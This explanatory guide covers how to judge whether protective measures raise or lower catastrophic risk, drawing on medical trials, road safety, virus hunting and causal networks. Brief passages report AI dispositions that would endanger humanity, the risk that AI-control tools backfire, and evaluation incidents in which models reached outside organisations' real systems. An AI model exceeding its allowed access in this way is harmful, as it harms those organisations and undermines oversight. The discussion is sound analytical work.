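# How to Analyse Measures That Might Raise or Lower Catastrophic Risk

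## What does it mean that the direction of a risk effect is unknown?

Governments, companies and researchers try to make catastrophes less likely by measures such as regulating a technology, watching for a threat, or testing a product before release. Some of these measures could also make a catastrophe more likely. The direction (or sign) of a measure's effect is whether, on balance, it raises or lowers the probability of the catastrophe. Analysts can often describe how a measure might help and how it might harm but can't say which effect is larger. This problem has a long history in medicine and environmental regulation, and it now comes up often in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence.

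A programme called DEEP VZN is a good example. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched it in October 2021, at a planned cost of $125 million, to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Knowing about a dangerous virus early gives health agencies time to prepare. But a field worker can catch a virus while collecting it, a laboratory can leak it, and a public description of the most dangerous ones could help someone who wanted to release one. Two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID in December 2021 to shut the programme down. BMJ Group reported in September 2023 that USAID had done so, and that the agency attributed the decision to "the relative risks and impact of our programming". According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, field work had not yet begun. We therefore can't learn from experience whether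 DEEP VZN would have prevented a pandemic or started one.

Evidence on collecting virus samples from wildlife in general also leaves it unclear whether the work raises or lowers risk. *Virus Field Research* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found benefits for responding to outbreaks but described the effect on preventing them as difficult to establish with certainty. The harms are also hard to establish, because it can be difficult to link a particular infection to a particular field trip.

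### Target risk, countervailing risk and net effect

The *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code (2022) defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. It uses "existential risk" only for outcomes that end in human extinction. An analyst has to specify which catastrophe, C, they mean before arguing about whether a measure raises or lowers its risk, because the same measure can make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely.

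The vocabulary for side effects comes from 1990s research on health and environmental regulation. In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators focused on one risk at a time and neglected the side effects of their rules, which they classified by the kind of harm and who bears it. The target risk is the one a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the measure creates or increases. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) compares regulation with medicine, where harm caused by treatment has long been called iatrogenic.

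According to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives by 1997 and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved for each death on the driver side, but only 5 on the passenger side. Wiener advised regulators to make the reduction in target risk exceed the increase in countervailing risk by as much as possible, allowing for the cost of the analysis itself, rather than forbid side effects or ignore them.

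For a catastrophe, that gap is a difference between two probabilities:

net effect = P(C | do(measure)) − P(C | do(no measure))

If the probability of C is 3% with the measure and 4% without it, the net effect is minus one percentage point and the measure is protective. A positive net effect means the measure is harmful. The notation do(...) comes from causal inference and marks an interventional probability, which is the probability of C if someone brings the measure about from outside. This can differ from the probability of C given that the measure happens to be in place. Suppose governments send virus hunters mainly to regions where animal viruses already jump to people. An analyst who only compared regions would find more outbreaks near the virus hunters, even if their work had prevented some.

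The second term of the formula needs as much care as the first, because a world without the measure also has risks. Wiener gives the example of workers who clean up toxic waste sites. Their accidents count as a countervailing risk of the clean-up only to the extent that they exceed the accidents the same workers would have had in other jobs.

Regulators could count deaths from airbags and change the design, but they can't learn this way about the largest risks. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends that regulators generally monitor their rules and revise them, but makes an exception for existential risks, which are too rare to learn from and too destructive to wait for. He thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for these risks. He adds that such precautions can bring "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs", in which reducing one catastrophic risk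 increases another. Anyone assessing these trade-offs has no record of past cases to count.

### Why a direction may be unknown

Analysts can be ignorant of a direction in three quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Analysts may know the opposing causal paths (the chains of causes that lead from the measure to the outcome) but not how large an effect each one has. Much of the dispute over DEEP VZN was of this kind. So is the dispute over laboratory work that makes pathogens more infectious or more deadly in order to study how they spread. GAO audited this work in January 2026, and CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that the auditors' sources broadly agreed that it carries inherent risks but disagreed about whether it had contributed to any vaccine or could help predict outbreaks. Better estimates of the size of each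 effect would help in such cases.

The direction of a measure's net effect on risk can remain unknown even after both the path that lowers risk and the path that raises it have been measured. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) gave AI models further training on different written accounts of the character they should have. The accounts described a virtuous agent, an agent subordinate to human authorities, and a generally helpful and harmless agent. The researchers then tested how readily the models endorsed or adopted behaviour that would endanger humanity in a very powerful AI, and separately how safe the models were in ordinary use. Training for subordination substantially reduced the dangerous dispositions, but it also made it more likely that a user could deliberately get the model to do unsafe things. The experiment shows the direction of each effect,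 but the two results are in different units. Nobody knows how much extra misuse would cancel a given reduction in the danger from the AI itself, and test scores do not directly measure the probability of a catastrophe.

In other cases the direction depends on a pivotal variable, a fact about the world that nobody has yet established. For a passenger airbag, the pivotal fact is whether an adult or a child is sitting in front of it, which is easy to check. The equivalent fact about AI is much harder to establish. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the problem in a July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If the main danger is that AI systems escape human control, it is probably better to have few AI projects under tight restrictions. If the main danger is that a small group of people uses AI to seize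 power, it is better to spread the technology widely. A policy of concentrating AI development could therefore reduce or increase risk depending on which danger is greater, and evidence on that question would improve the analysis more than a more detailed model of the policy.

Finally, there may be paths that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this state unawareness, and they disagree about how to act in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought a version of the problem to the attention of people who work on catastrophic risk. His *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. He gives the example of a hiker who has been fine-tuning a route, working out how much water to carry, and then notices that the magnet has come loose in the compass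 on which all that reasoning depended.

Crucial considerations can arrive one after another and point in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. He climbs one about funding for nanotechnology, partly following the engineer Eric Drexler:

- Fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
- Do not fund it, because it could produce new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it after all, since someone will develop it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
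- Do not, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
- Do, because serious preparation will start only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer.
- Oppose it, because it would be safer for superintelligent AI, which could remove the danger from nanotechnology, to arrive first.
- Do not oppose it, because that would alienate scientists whose cooperation matters elsewhere.

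Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the ladder ends there. Several of the steps are debatable, but the example still works if some of them are wrong. An analyst who stopped at any step would have had a reasonable-looking argument for a direction that the next step reversed.

Bostrom suggests that ladders of this kind are less common in private life because billions of people have tried to live well and have seen the results. Plans for the distant future have had no such feedback, and even goals that sound obviously good become doubtful on that scale. One of his examples is preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, which could backfire because a small disaster may prompt a society to build the safeguards that later protect it from a large one.

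### "Probably helps" and "helps on average"

A measure can be more likely to help than to harm and still raise the risk. Suppose that an analyst gives a measure a 60% chance of cutting the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by 2 points. The average change is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+2) = −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 percentage points.

The measure probably helps, but on the analyst's own figures, taking it raises the probability of catastrophe by an average of 0.2 points. For a decision that has to be made now, that average is the net effect. The break-even value is the size of the possible harm at which the net effect is zero. Here it is 1.5 points, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The measure lowers risk on average if the possible harm is smaller than this and raises it if the harm is larger.

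A measure that will probably reduce risk can still raise it on average if the possible harm is unlikely but large. In an invented example, a measure has a 99% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 points and a 1% chance of raising it by 2 points. It almost certainly helps, but on average it raises the risk by about 0.01 points. Similarly, a measure that will probably do slight harm can be worth taking for a small chance of a large reduction in risk. Estimating the net effect therefore requires the sizes of the possible benefits and harms, as well as the probability that the measure will do more good than harm.

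### How sure are people in AI safety?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether people can be 60% confident that a well-defined AI safety project does good, or whether the odds are closer to 51 to 49. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He expects the figure to move towards "50+ε%", or barely above half, as people learn more of the relevant considerations.

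His examples came from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A promising technique might draw people away from another that would have worked. It might make people think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Or it might give a malicious group reliable control of a powerful system.

Karnofsky's remark applies more narrowly than it seems to when quoted alone. He was talking about the effect of a person's work on the whole long-run future, over billions of years, and he said that bed nets against malaria would also come out close to 50/50 on that measure. He largely accepted Wiblin's 60/40 for work with a smaller scope. Whether a measure raises or lowers the probability of one specified catastrophe is a smaller question, so his figure does not directly apply to it.

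He also thought that doubling the number of people on every kind of safety work would have better odds than 51 to 49, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. This is correct under simple assumptions, but the odds improve slowly. If each project has a 51% chance of doing good, all effects are the same size and the projects are independent, then 100 projects together have about a 54% chance of doing more good than harm, and 10,000 have about 98%. The result depends heavily on independence, because projects that rest on the same mistaken belief will fail together, however many there are.

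Karnofsky's remark prompted *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), which sets out the dangers that Schmied himself takes seriously. The political dangers are bad regulation, a higher risk of conflict between great powers, and activism that turns people against the cause. The safety field itself might lose integrity as it grows, or produce weak work that creates false assurance. Attempts to control AI systems might set those systems against people. Safety work can also have capability side effects, which are advances in what AI can do that speed up the technology the work was meant to make safe. Schmied points out that AI safety activity contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

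Other entries are doubts about whether preventing C is worth as much as people assume. Schmied suggests that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and that future AIs may matter morally in their own right. Estimating a measure's net effect on the probability of C could not resolve these doubts.

Alongside his list, Schmied gives a "maybe 60%" chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, an estimate he says he holds very loosely. As the arithmetic above shows, a 60% chance of benefit is compatible with an average effect in either direction. He said in the comments that people had known every item on the list in principle for several years, but he thought it unlikely that anyone knew them all. A reader added that security software needs deep access to the systems it protects and has a long history of giving attackers new ways in, and that tools for controlling AI could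 do the same.

Three kinds of AI work raise the question of direction especially sharply:

- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in 2026 and identified three incidents in which its models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, after what Anthropic described as a misconfiguration that connected the tests to the open internet.
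- Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It might expose a model that is deceiving its developers, and it might also show developers how to build a more capable one.
- Defensive AI protects against attacks or disasters, for example by finding and repairing flaws in software. An attacker can use the same skill to find a flaw and exploit it before anyone has made the repair.

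## How often do protective measures backfire, and can experts tell in advance?

Doctors, criminologists and road-safety researchers have faced this problem many times. They have an advantage over people who work on catastrophes because they can often compare outcomes for large numbers of people with and without a measure. In some well-known cases, the results contradicted what most experts expected.

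### Heart drugs, hormones and prison visits

In the 1980s cardiologists wanted to prevent sudden deaths among heart attack survivors. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats died at about four times the rate of the others, and two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) describes a widespread belief that the drugs should therefore save lives, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown this. By April 1989 more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of them, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

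The trial, known as CAST, tested the belief. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, so the drugs had their intended immediate effect in everyone who entered the main comparison. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Within an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

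The planners were confident enough to design a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, reasoning that the trial's purpose was not to prove harm. Fortunately, the independent board that monitored the trial added a threshold for harm before it saw any results. Even so, harm was hard to recognise at first. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups labelled only X and Y. It decided that the numbers were too small to act on, or even to ask which group was which. Seven months later it stopped both drugs. Patients on a third drug, moricizine, were then doing slightly better than those on its placebo, so the board let that drug continue. In a later phase of the trial, 17 patients died suddenly during their first two weeks on moricizine, against 3 on placebo.

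The cardiologists had treated a predictor of death as if it were a cause. Patients with few extra heartbeats had a low death rate, but using these drugs to suppress the extra beats led to a high death rate.

Philosophers disagree about what the case shows, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. Howick uses it to argue that statistics from trials are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman thinks the case can't support that conclusion, because the drug companies' money had distorted what doctors believed. Maloney mentions in an editorial that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause dangerous rhythms, which gives Holman some support. If Holman is right, experts with nothing to gain might have judged the drugs more accurately.

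Hormone therapy after the menopause is a messier case. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because women who took hormones had less heart disease than women who didn't. A 1998 analysis that pooled observational studies estimated that women who took oestrogen and progestin together had about a third less heart disease.

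*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take the two hormones or a placebo. After an average of 5.2 years, the rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher in the hormone group (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%). For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Overall mortality hardly differed between the groups. Because the treatment raised some risks and lowered others, the investigators had to combine several outcomes in one index to conclude that the harms were greater.

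The effect may also depend on age. In *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms*, Rossouw, Aragaki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial data for women with hot flashes and similar symptoms. Shaughnessy's summary for family doctors gives their estimates for cardiovascular disease as 15% lower risk with hormones at ages 50 to 59 and 31% higher at 60 to 69, neither statistically significant. Dela Cruz (2025) reports in *Menopausal hormone therapy poses cardiac risk for older women* that the risk nearly doubled with oestrogen alone at 70 and over. More than twenty years after the first results, it is still uncertain whether hormones help or harm the hearts of women in their fifties. Doctors can recommend hormones to these women for other reasons, and in October 2026 CBS News' *New guidelines back use of hormone therapy for menopause, perimenopause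 symptoms* reported that the main US body of obstetricians now recommends them for many women with hot flashes.

"Scared Straight" programmes tried to frighten teenagers out of crime by taking those who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, into prisons where inmates described life there as brutally as they could. A 1978 documentary made the programme at Rahway prison in New Jersey famous. It claimed that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, but it had no comparison group. The criminologist James Finckenauer found that 41% of teenagers who attended the Rahway programme committed new offences within six months, compared with 11% of a group who did not attend.

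That study was small, but its result was not a fluke. In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino and colleagues (2013) collected nine randomised trials with nearly 1,000 participants. Across the seven with usable results, the programmes raised the odds of offending by a factor of about 1.7. If half of a group would have offended anyway, this implies that about 63% would offend after a prison visit.

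### Airbags and careless drivers

Early passenger-side airbags saved about five people for each one they killed, but all the dead were children. Unless many of the people saved were also children, these airbags made the front seat more dangerous for children. Wiener uses the case to distinguish two kinds of remedy. A less powerful bag kills fewer children but also saves fewer adults, while a "smart" bag could protect both better.

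In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive less carefully when their cars protect them better, a response now called risk compensation. He estimated that it cancelled practically the whole benefit of the US safety standards of the 1960s. Some of the data suggested that the standards had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

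In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested whether seat belts make drivers careless. People may buckle up more where the roads are more dangerous, so a simple comparison of states would be misleading. Cohen and Einav instead used the changes in belt use that followed new laws. If belts made drivers careless, deaths should have risen among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's belt doesn't protect. They found no significant increase in those deaths, and total deaths fell, though by less than the US road-safety agency had assumed.

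Peltzman's mechanism is plausible, and some drivers probably take more risks when they wear a belt. But the effect was too small to cancel the protection that belts give. An argument that a measure could backfire is therefore weak until someone has estimated how large the backfire would be.

### How common is harm?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often measures backfire, because people remember them for being surprising. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) provides something closer to a base rate. It covered 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, mostly from 2003 to 2017, of which 1,644 tested a practice that doctors were already using. In 396 of those 1,644 trials (24%), the practice was no better than an older or lesser form of care, which the researchers call a medical reversal. A similar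 survey of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%).

Most of the practices in these medical reversals were ineffective rather than harmful, though. A protective measure that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe can still make it more likely by wasting money and attention or creating false assurance, but otherwise it leaves the probability unchanged.

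Herrera-Perez and colleagues don't count harmful practices separately, but they describe 20 of the reversals in some detail. In four of these, patients did significantly worse on something the practice was supposed to improve:

- Patients with an inflamed eye had poorer vision after seven years with a drug implant than with ordinary drugs.
- Dieters who wore activity trackers lost 3.5 kg in two years, while those without them lost 5.9 kg.
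- People whose hearts had stopped were less likely to recover good brain function if a machine did the chest compressions.
- Bypass patients were more likely to die within five years if surgeons operated on a beating heart.

In a few more of the 20, including compression stockings after a stroke, the practice failed at its main purpose and caused extra complications. The rest showed little or no difference. The researchers picked the examples for variety, not at random, so four in 20 is only a hint. If that proportion held for all 396, about 5% of the trials of established practices would have found that the practice made things worse. Even this rough figure is hard to apply elsewhere, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, which raises the figure. Also, most of the four examples compared the practice with another treatment, so a worse result doesn't mean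 that patients would have been better off with no treatment.

Side effects are much more common than net harm. Wiener cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of admissions and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. These figures don't imply that hospitals kill more people than they save. Wiener similarly thinks government regulation has almost surely helped more than it has hurt, though this is difficult to test because nobody can observe the same decades without the rules.

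### Can people predict the results?

CAST's monitors were surprised, but one case is weak evidence of how well experts predict in general. Behavioural scientists have studied this directly by asking people to forecast the results of experiments before seeing them.

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how well experts can forecast the results of an experiment in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid or encouraged thousands of online workers in different ways to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much effort each of 15 methods would produce. The average of the experts' forecasts was quite accurate, and closer to the truth than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience did no better than the others. When the task was only to rank the methods, people without expertise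 did as well as the experts. The experiment also found that a tiny payment did not make people work less hard than no payment, a backfire that some psychologists think can happen.

*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers tested 54 programmes for getting people to exercise, each designed by scientists who believed it would work, on about 61,000 members of an American fitness chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly gym visits during the four weeks they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Outside judges who were asked to forecast the results could not tell which programmes would do best.

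Two differences between the studies may explain the gap. Some of DellaVigna and Pope's methods differed greatly, for example in how much money participants were paid, and the experts knew the results of three versions before they forecast the rest. Milkman's programmes were similar to each other and had similar effects. Neither study was mainly a test of whether experts can predict if a measure will help or harm. An expert can be poor at ranking programmes that all help a little and still be good at spotting one that does harm, or the other way round.

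### Can language models?

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked AI systems to predict the direction of policies' effects. The test covers 40 policies whose effects economists and social scientists have measured, including Scared Straight. It sorts them by whether an informed layperson would expect the result. In one counterintuitive case, a group of Israeli daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late. Four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question ten times under each of five prompts.

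The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, but the yes-or-no questions inflate that figure. The models got 98.7% of them right, and the correct answer to all 14 was "no". The other 26 questions asked what would have happened to some outcome without the policy: an increase, a decrease or no significant change. Here accuracy was 69.3%, and it was practically the same for obvious cases (68.2%) as for counterintuitive ones (69%). The prompt made far more difference:

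| Prompt | All 26 direction questions | The 8 counterintuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| List mechanisms and confounders, then answer | 94% | 85% |
| "Some analysts argue" the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

He's main finding is that thinking step by step helped less where the answer was surprising, raising accuracy by 13.8 percentage points on the counterintuitive cases and by 26.7 on the obvious ones. He's explanation is that the first step of the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and the later steps only partly correct it. Taking a majority vote over the ten answers raised accuracy on the counterintuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so most of the errors were consistent rather than random.

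The wording of the questions could explain some of the errors. The fines increased lateness, but the correct answer is "decrease" because the question is about a world without fines. Even a model with the right information could easily reverse the sign, which might be why the models did so badly on obvious cases until they were prompted to reason first.

The best model, GPT-5.2, was right on 94.5% of the counterintuitive questions and the worst, GPT-4.1, on 43.2%. All four models are older than those now in use. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63% and 65% on the whole set, well below the models' average. But He deliberately chose prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have been remembering results rather than predicting them. He argues against this because the models did no better on studies with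 more citations, but that is weak evidence when every study on the list is well known. A high score shows that a model can report the direction of an effect that someone has already measured, but nobody has measured the effects of a precaution against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The last row of the table matters more for risk analysis. Adding one sentence about what unnamed analysts believed halved the models' accuracy. People who ask a model about a disputed measure will often reveal which answer they expect without meaning to.

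### What carries over to catastrophes

Researchers can't run trials like these on measures against catastrophic risk. CAST gave a clear answer within two years because dozens of its patients died. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a measure would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to observe about 4,700 years with the measure and as many without it. They would also need the world to survive each catastrophe and otherwise stay the same. For the same reason, nobody can score forecasts of catastrophic risk as DellaVigna and Pope scored theirs.

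The base rate from that survey of medical treatments is only a rough guide to measures against catastrophic risk. It suggests that a measure knowledgeable people believe in is more likely to be useless than harmful. But doctors had at least seen patients recover or die after the treatments surveyed. Advocates of a measure against an unprecedented catastrophe have seen nothing comparable, so their beliefs deserve less trust than a doctor's.

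CAST's lesson about proxies applies even more strongly to rare disasters, because people who work on them have to judge a measure by something they can observe, such as the number of viruses found or a score on a safety test. The extra heartbeats in CAST were a better proxy than most, since they predicted death in large studies. The drugs reduced them in every patient in the main comparison but increased the risk of death.

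Findings about whether a measure helps or harms also generalise poorly from one group to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied CAST's result too broadly, extending it from recent heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. An AI safety measure that helps at one company, or with one generation of models, could likewise have a different effect elsewhere.

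The most practical precedent is the monitoring board's threshold for harm, because using it doesn't require repeating the disaster. The board decided what would count as evidence of harm while it still expected the drugs to work. A programme to collect animal viruses could likewise decide in advance how many field workers' infections or laboratory accidents would count as evidence of harm. Such infections and accidents are far more common than pandemics, and the programme could cause a pandemic through one of them.

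## How are opposed causal paths traced and added up?

Nobody can run trials of measures against catastrophes, so analysts usually reason about them one causal path at a time. They list the ways a measure could help or harm, decide whether each path raises or lowers the risk, and then try to add the paths up. Regulators have argued for decades about how to draw up the list fairly. Computer science provides a precise theory for adding up the paths.

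### Sorting the side effects

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener classified a countervailing risk by whether it is the same kind of risk as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four types:

| | Same kind of risk | Different kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset: a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners linked to cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which tests then linked to cancer too | Risk substitution: a flame retardant called Tris protected children in pyjamas from fire but raised their risk of some cancers |
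| Different people | Risk transfer: stripping asbestos out of a school protects the pupils but exposes the removal workers to loose fibres | Risk transformation: spraying mosquito larvae protects the public from West Nile virus but exposes the sprayers to chemicals |

The West Nile example comes from *Tools for Comparative Analysis of Alternatives* by Hofstetter, Bare and colleagues (2002). The others come from *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* by the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz (2002).

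In a risk offset, both effects are measured in the same unit and fall on the same people, so an analyst can subtract one from the other. In the table's other cases, someone also has to judge how many burns are as bad as one cancer, or whether it is fair to protect pupils at the workers' expense. Analysts of catastrophic risk avoid part of this difficulty by specifying one catastrophe, C, and counting only each path's effect on the probability of C. The difficulty remains when a measure against one catastrophe makes a different one more likely.

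Sometimes one effect is so much larger than the other that the judgement hardly matters. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's (1996) review of the book, describes two such cases. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic contaminants, but the added cancer risk is minute compared with the reduction in heart disease. Putting less chlorine in drinking water would lower cancer risk, but the increase in waterborne disease would probably overwhelm that benefit.

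It is harder to know when to stop listing effects. Graham and Wiener compared a decision's consequences to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, but Hofstetter and colleagues complain that they gave little guidance on which ripples to analyse. The most direct effects aren't always the largest. Hofstetter and colleagues cite two studies, one of building codes and one of a pesticide ban, in which most of the deaths counted came from lost income, because people who have to pay more for housing or food spend less on their own health and safety. Estimates of this effect range from one death per $5 million of lost income to one per $40 million, and they are disputed, partly because illness also makes people poorer. Wiener later advised tracing a further ripple only if the improvement to the decision is likely to outweigh the expense and delay of the extra analysis.

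### Side benefits

Rascoff and Revesz object that this kind of analysis looks only for side harms. A countervailing risk is by definition a harm, so an analyst who searches for countervailing risks will never find a side benefit, and the results will be biased against regulation. Yet examples of side benefits are easy to find. US limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air, also significantly reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Policies that cut greenhouse gases tend to reduce ordinary air pollution as well. Rascoff and Revesz see no convincing reason to expect side benefits to be rarer than side harms.

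They also describe what the bias can do in practice. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of proposed limits on more than six hundred workplace air contaminants, arguing that the rule could make workers less healthy by causing them to lose jobs and income. Congressional auditors found that the office had applied the method incorrectly and had used it to get round a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits, and the office backed down.

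The method worked better in a court case about ozone. Ozone near the ground damages the lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes cataracts and skin cancer. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its ozone limits, industry groups complained that it had ignored the second effect, and a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to consider it. The agency then concluded that the extra harm to eyes and skin was negligible compared with the benefit to breathing, so the tighter limits would still do more good than harm. Two economists thought it had given the evidence of that harm too little weight.

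Wiener now says that analysts should count both "countervailing harms and co-benefits", and that the 1995 book already said so. According to Rascoff and Revesz, the book also defended paying less attention to side benefits, on the grounds of political incentives. The two camps now agree that side benefits should count as well as harms. Hofstetter and colleagues include benefits in the pond metaphor by noting that ripples have valleys as well as hills. For example, a city that closes its parks at dusk to prevent mosquito bites may also have less crime. An analyst who asks only "how could this backfire?" will list only harms and calculate a net effect that is too pessimistic.

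### Adding paths when only their signs are known

In 1990 the computer scientist Michael Wellman introduced qualitative probabilistic networks, a way to combine causal paths without numbers. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is a direct influence of one variable on another. An arrow is marked + if the influence is positive, − if it is negative, or ? if its direction varies or is unknown. Two variables with no influence between them have the sign 0 and usually no arrow.

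Liu and Wellman (1998) give the exact definition in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. Let F(z | x, y) be the probability that Z is at or below the level z, when X has the value x and the other direct causes of Z have the values y. X has a positive influence on Z if, whenever x₂ is higher than x₁,

F(z | x₂, y) ≤ F(z | x₁, y) for every z and every y.

Raising X must never make low values of Z more likely, whatever the values of the other causes. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If Z is a yes-or-no event such as a catastrophe, the condition is that raising X never lowers its probability.

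Suppose a measure halves the chance of an epidemic with more than a thousand deaths, from 10% to 5%, but doubles the chance of one with more than a million, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Under this strict definition, its influence on the number of deaths gets a "?", because it shifts one part of the distribution down and another up. The influence has a definite sign once the analyst specifies which of the two epidemics counts as C.

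Signs multiply along a path, for a reason that Renooij and van der Gaag (1999) show in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*. Suppose that A affects C only through B, and that all three are yes-or-no events. Then

P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)] × [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)].

A path's effect is the product of its links' effects, so two negative links make a positive path. When several paths connect the same two variables, the analyst adds the paths' signs.

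| Multiply along a path | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | − | 0 | ? |
| − | − | + | 0 | ? |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ? | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

| Add across paths | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | ? | + | ? |
| − | ? | − | − | ? |
| 0 | + | − | 0 | ? |
| ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Liu and Wellman give the example of a person deciding whether to have a flu shot. The shot makes flu less likely (−), and flu reduces well-being (−), so the path through flu is (−) × (−) = +. The shot also makes pain more likely (+), and pain reduces well-being (−), so the path through pain is (+) × (−) = −. Adding + and − gives "?". The signs of the individual arrows are not in doubt, but they can't show whether to have the shot.

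The dispute over DEEP VZN, the cancelled virus-hunting programme, has the same shape.

### Where a "?" comes from and how it spreads

A "?" usually spreads to other parts of the diagram. If well-being affects whether the person sees a doctor, then the effect of the flu shot on seeing a doctor is also "?", however sure the analyst is about the rest of the diagram. In the standard procedure for tracing a change through a network, every node starts at 0 and can change at most twice, first to + or − and then to "?", which is permanent. This limit makes the procedure fast, but one unresolved conflict near the start can make most of a large diagram uninformative.

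A "?" can arise for two reasons. The effect's direction may depend on a pivotal variable, as it does with passenger airbags, so that no single sign is correct. Or the effect may have a definite direction that the analyst lost by leaving out the numbers. Liu and Wellman point out that if the flu shot and well-being are both yes-or-no variables, a model with all the probabilities filled in must give a definite answer.

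It helps to find the node where the conflict enters. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2000) gives an algorithm for this. In its example, three connected nodes all come out as "?", but the arrows between them don't conflict, so settling the sign of the earliest node would settle the other two. Two conflicting paths lead into that node, and instead of "?" the algorithm returns the sign of whichever path is stronger. An analyst can do the same by hand, and a diagram full of question marks often contains only one or two real conflicts.

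### Using as few numbers as possible

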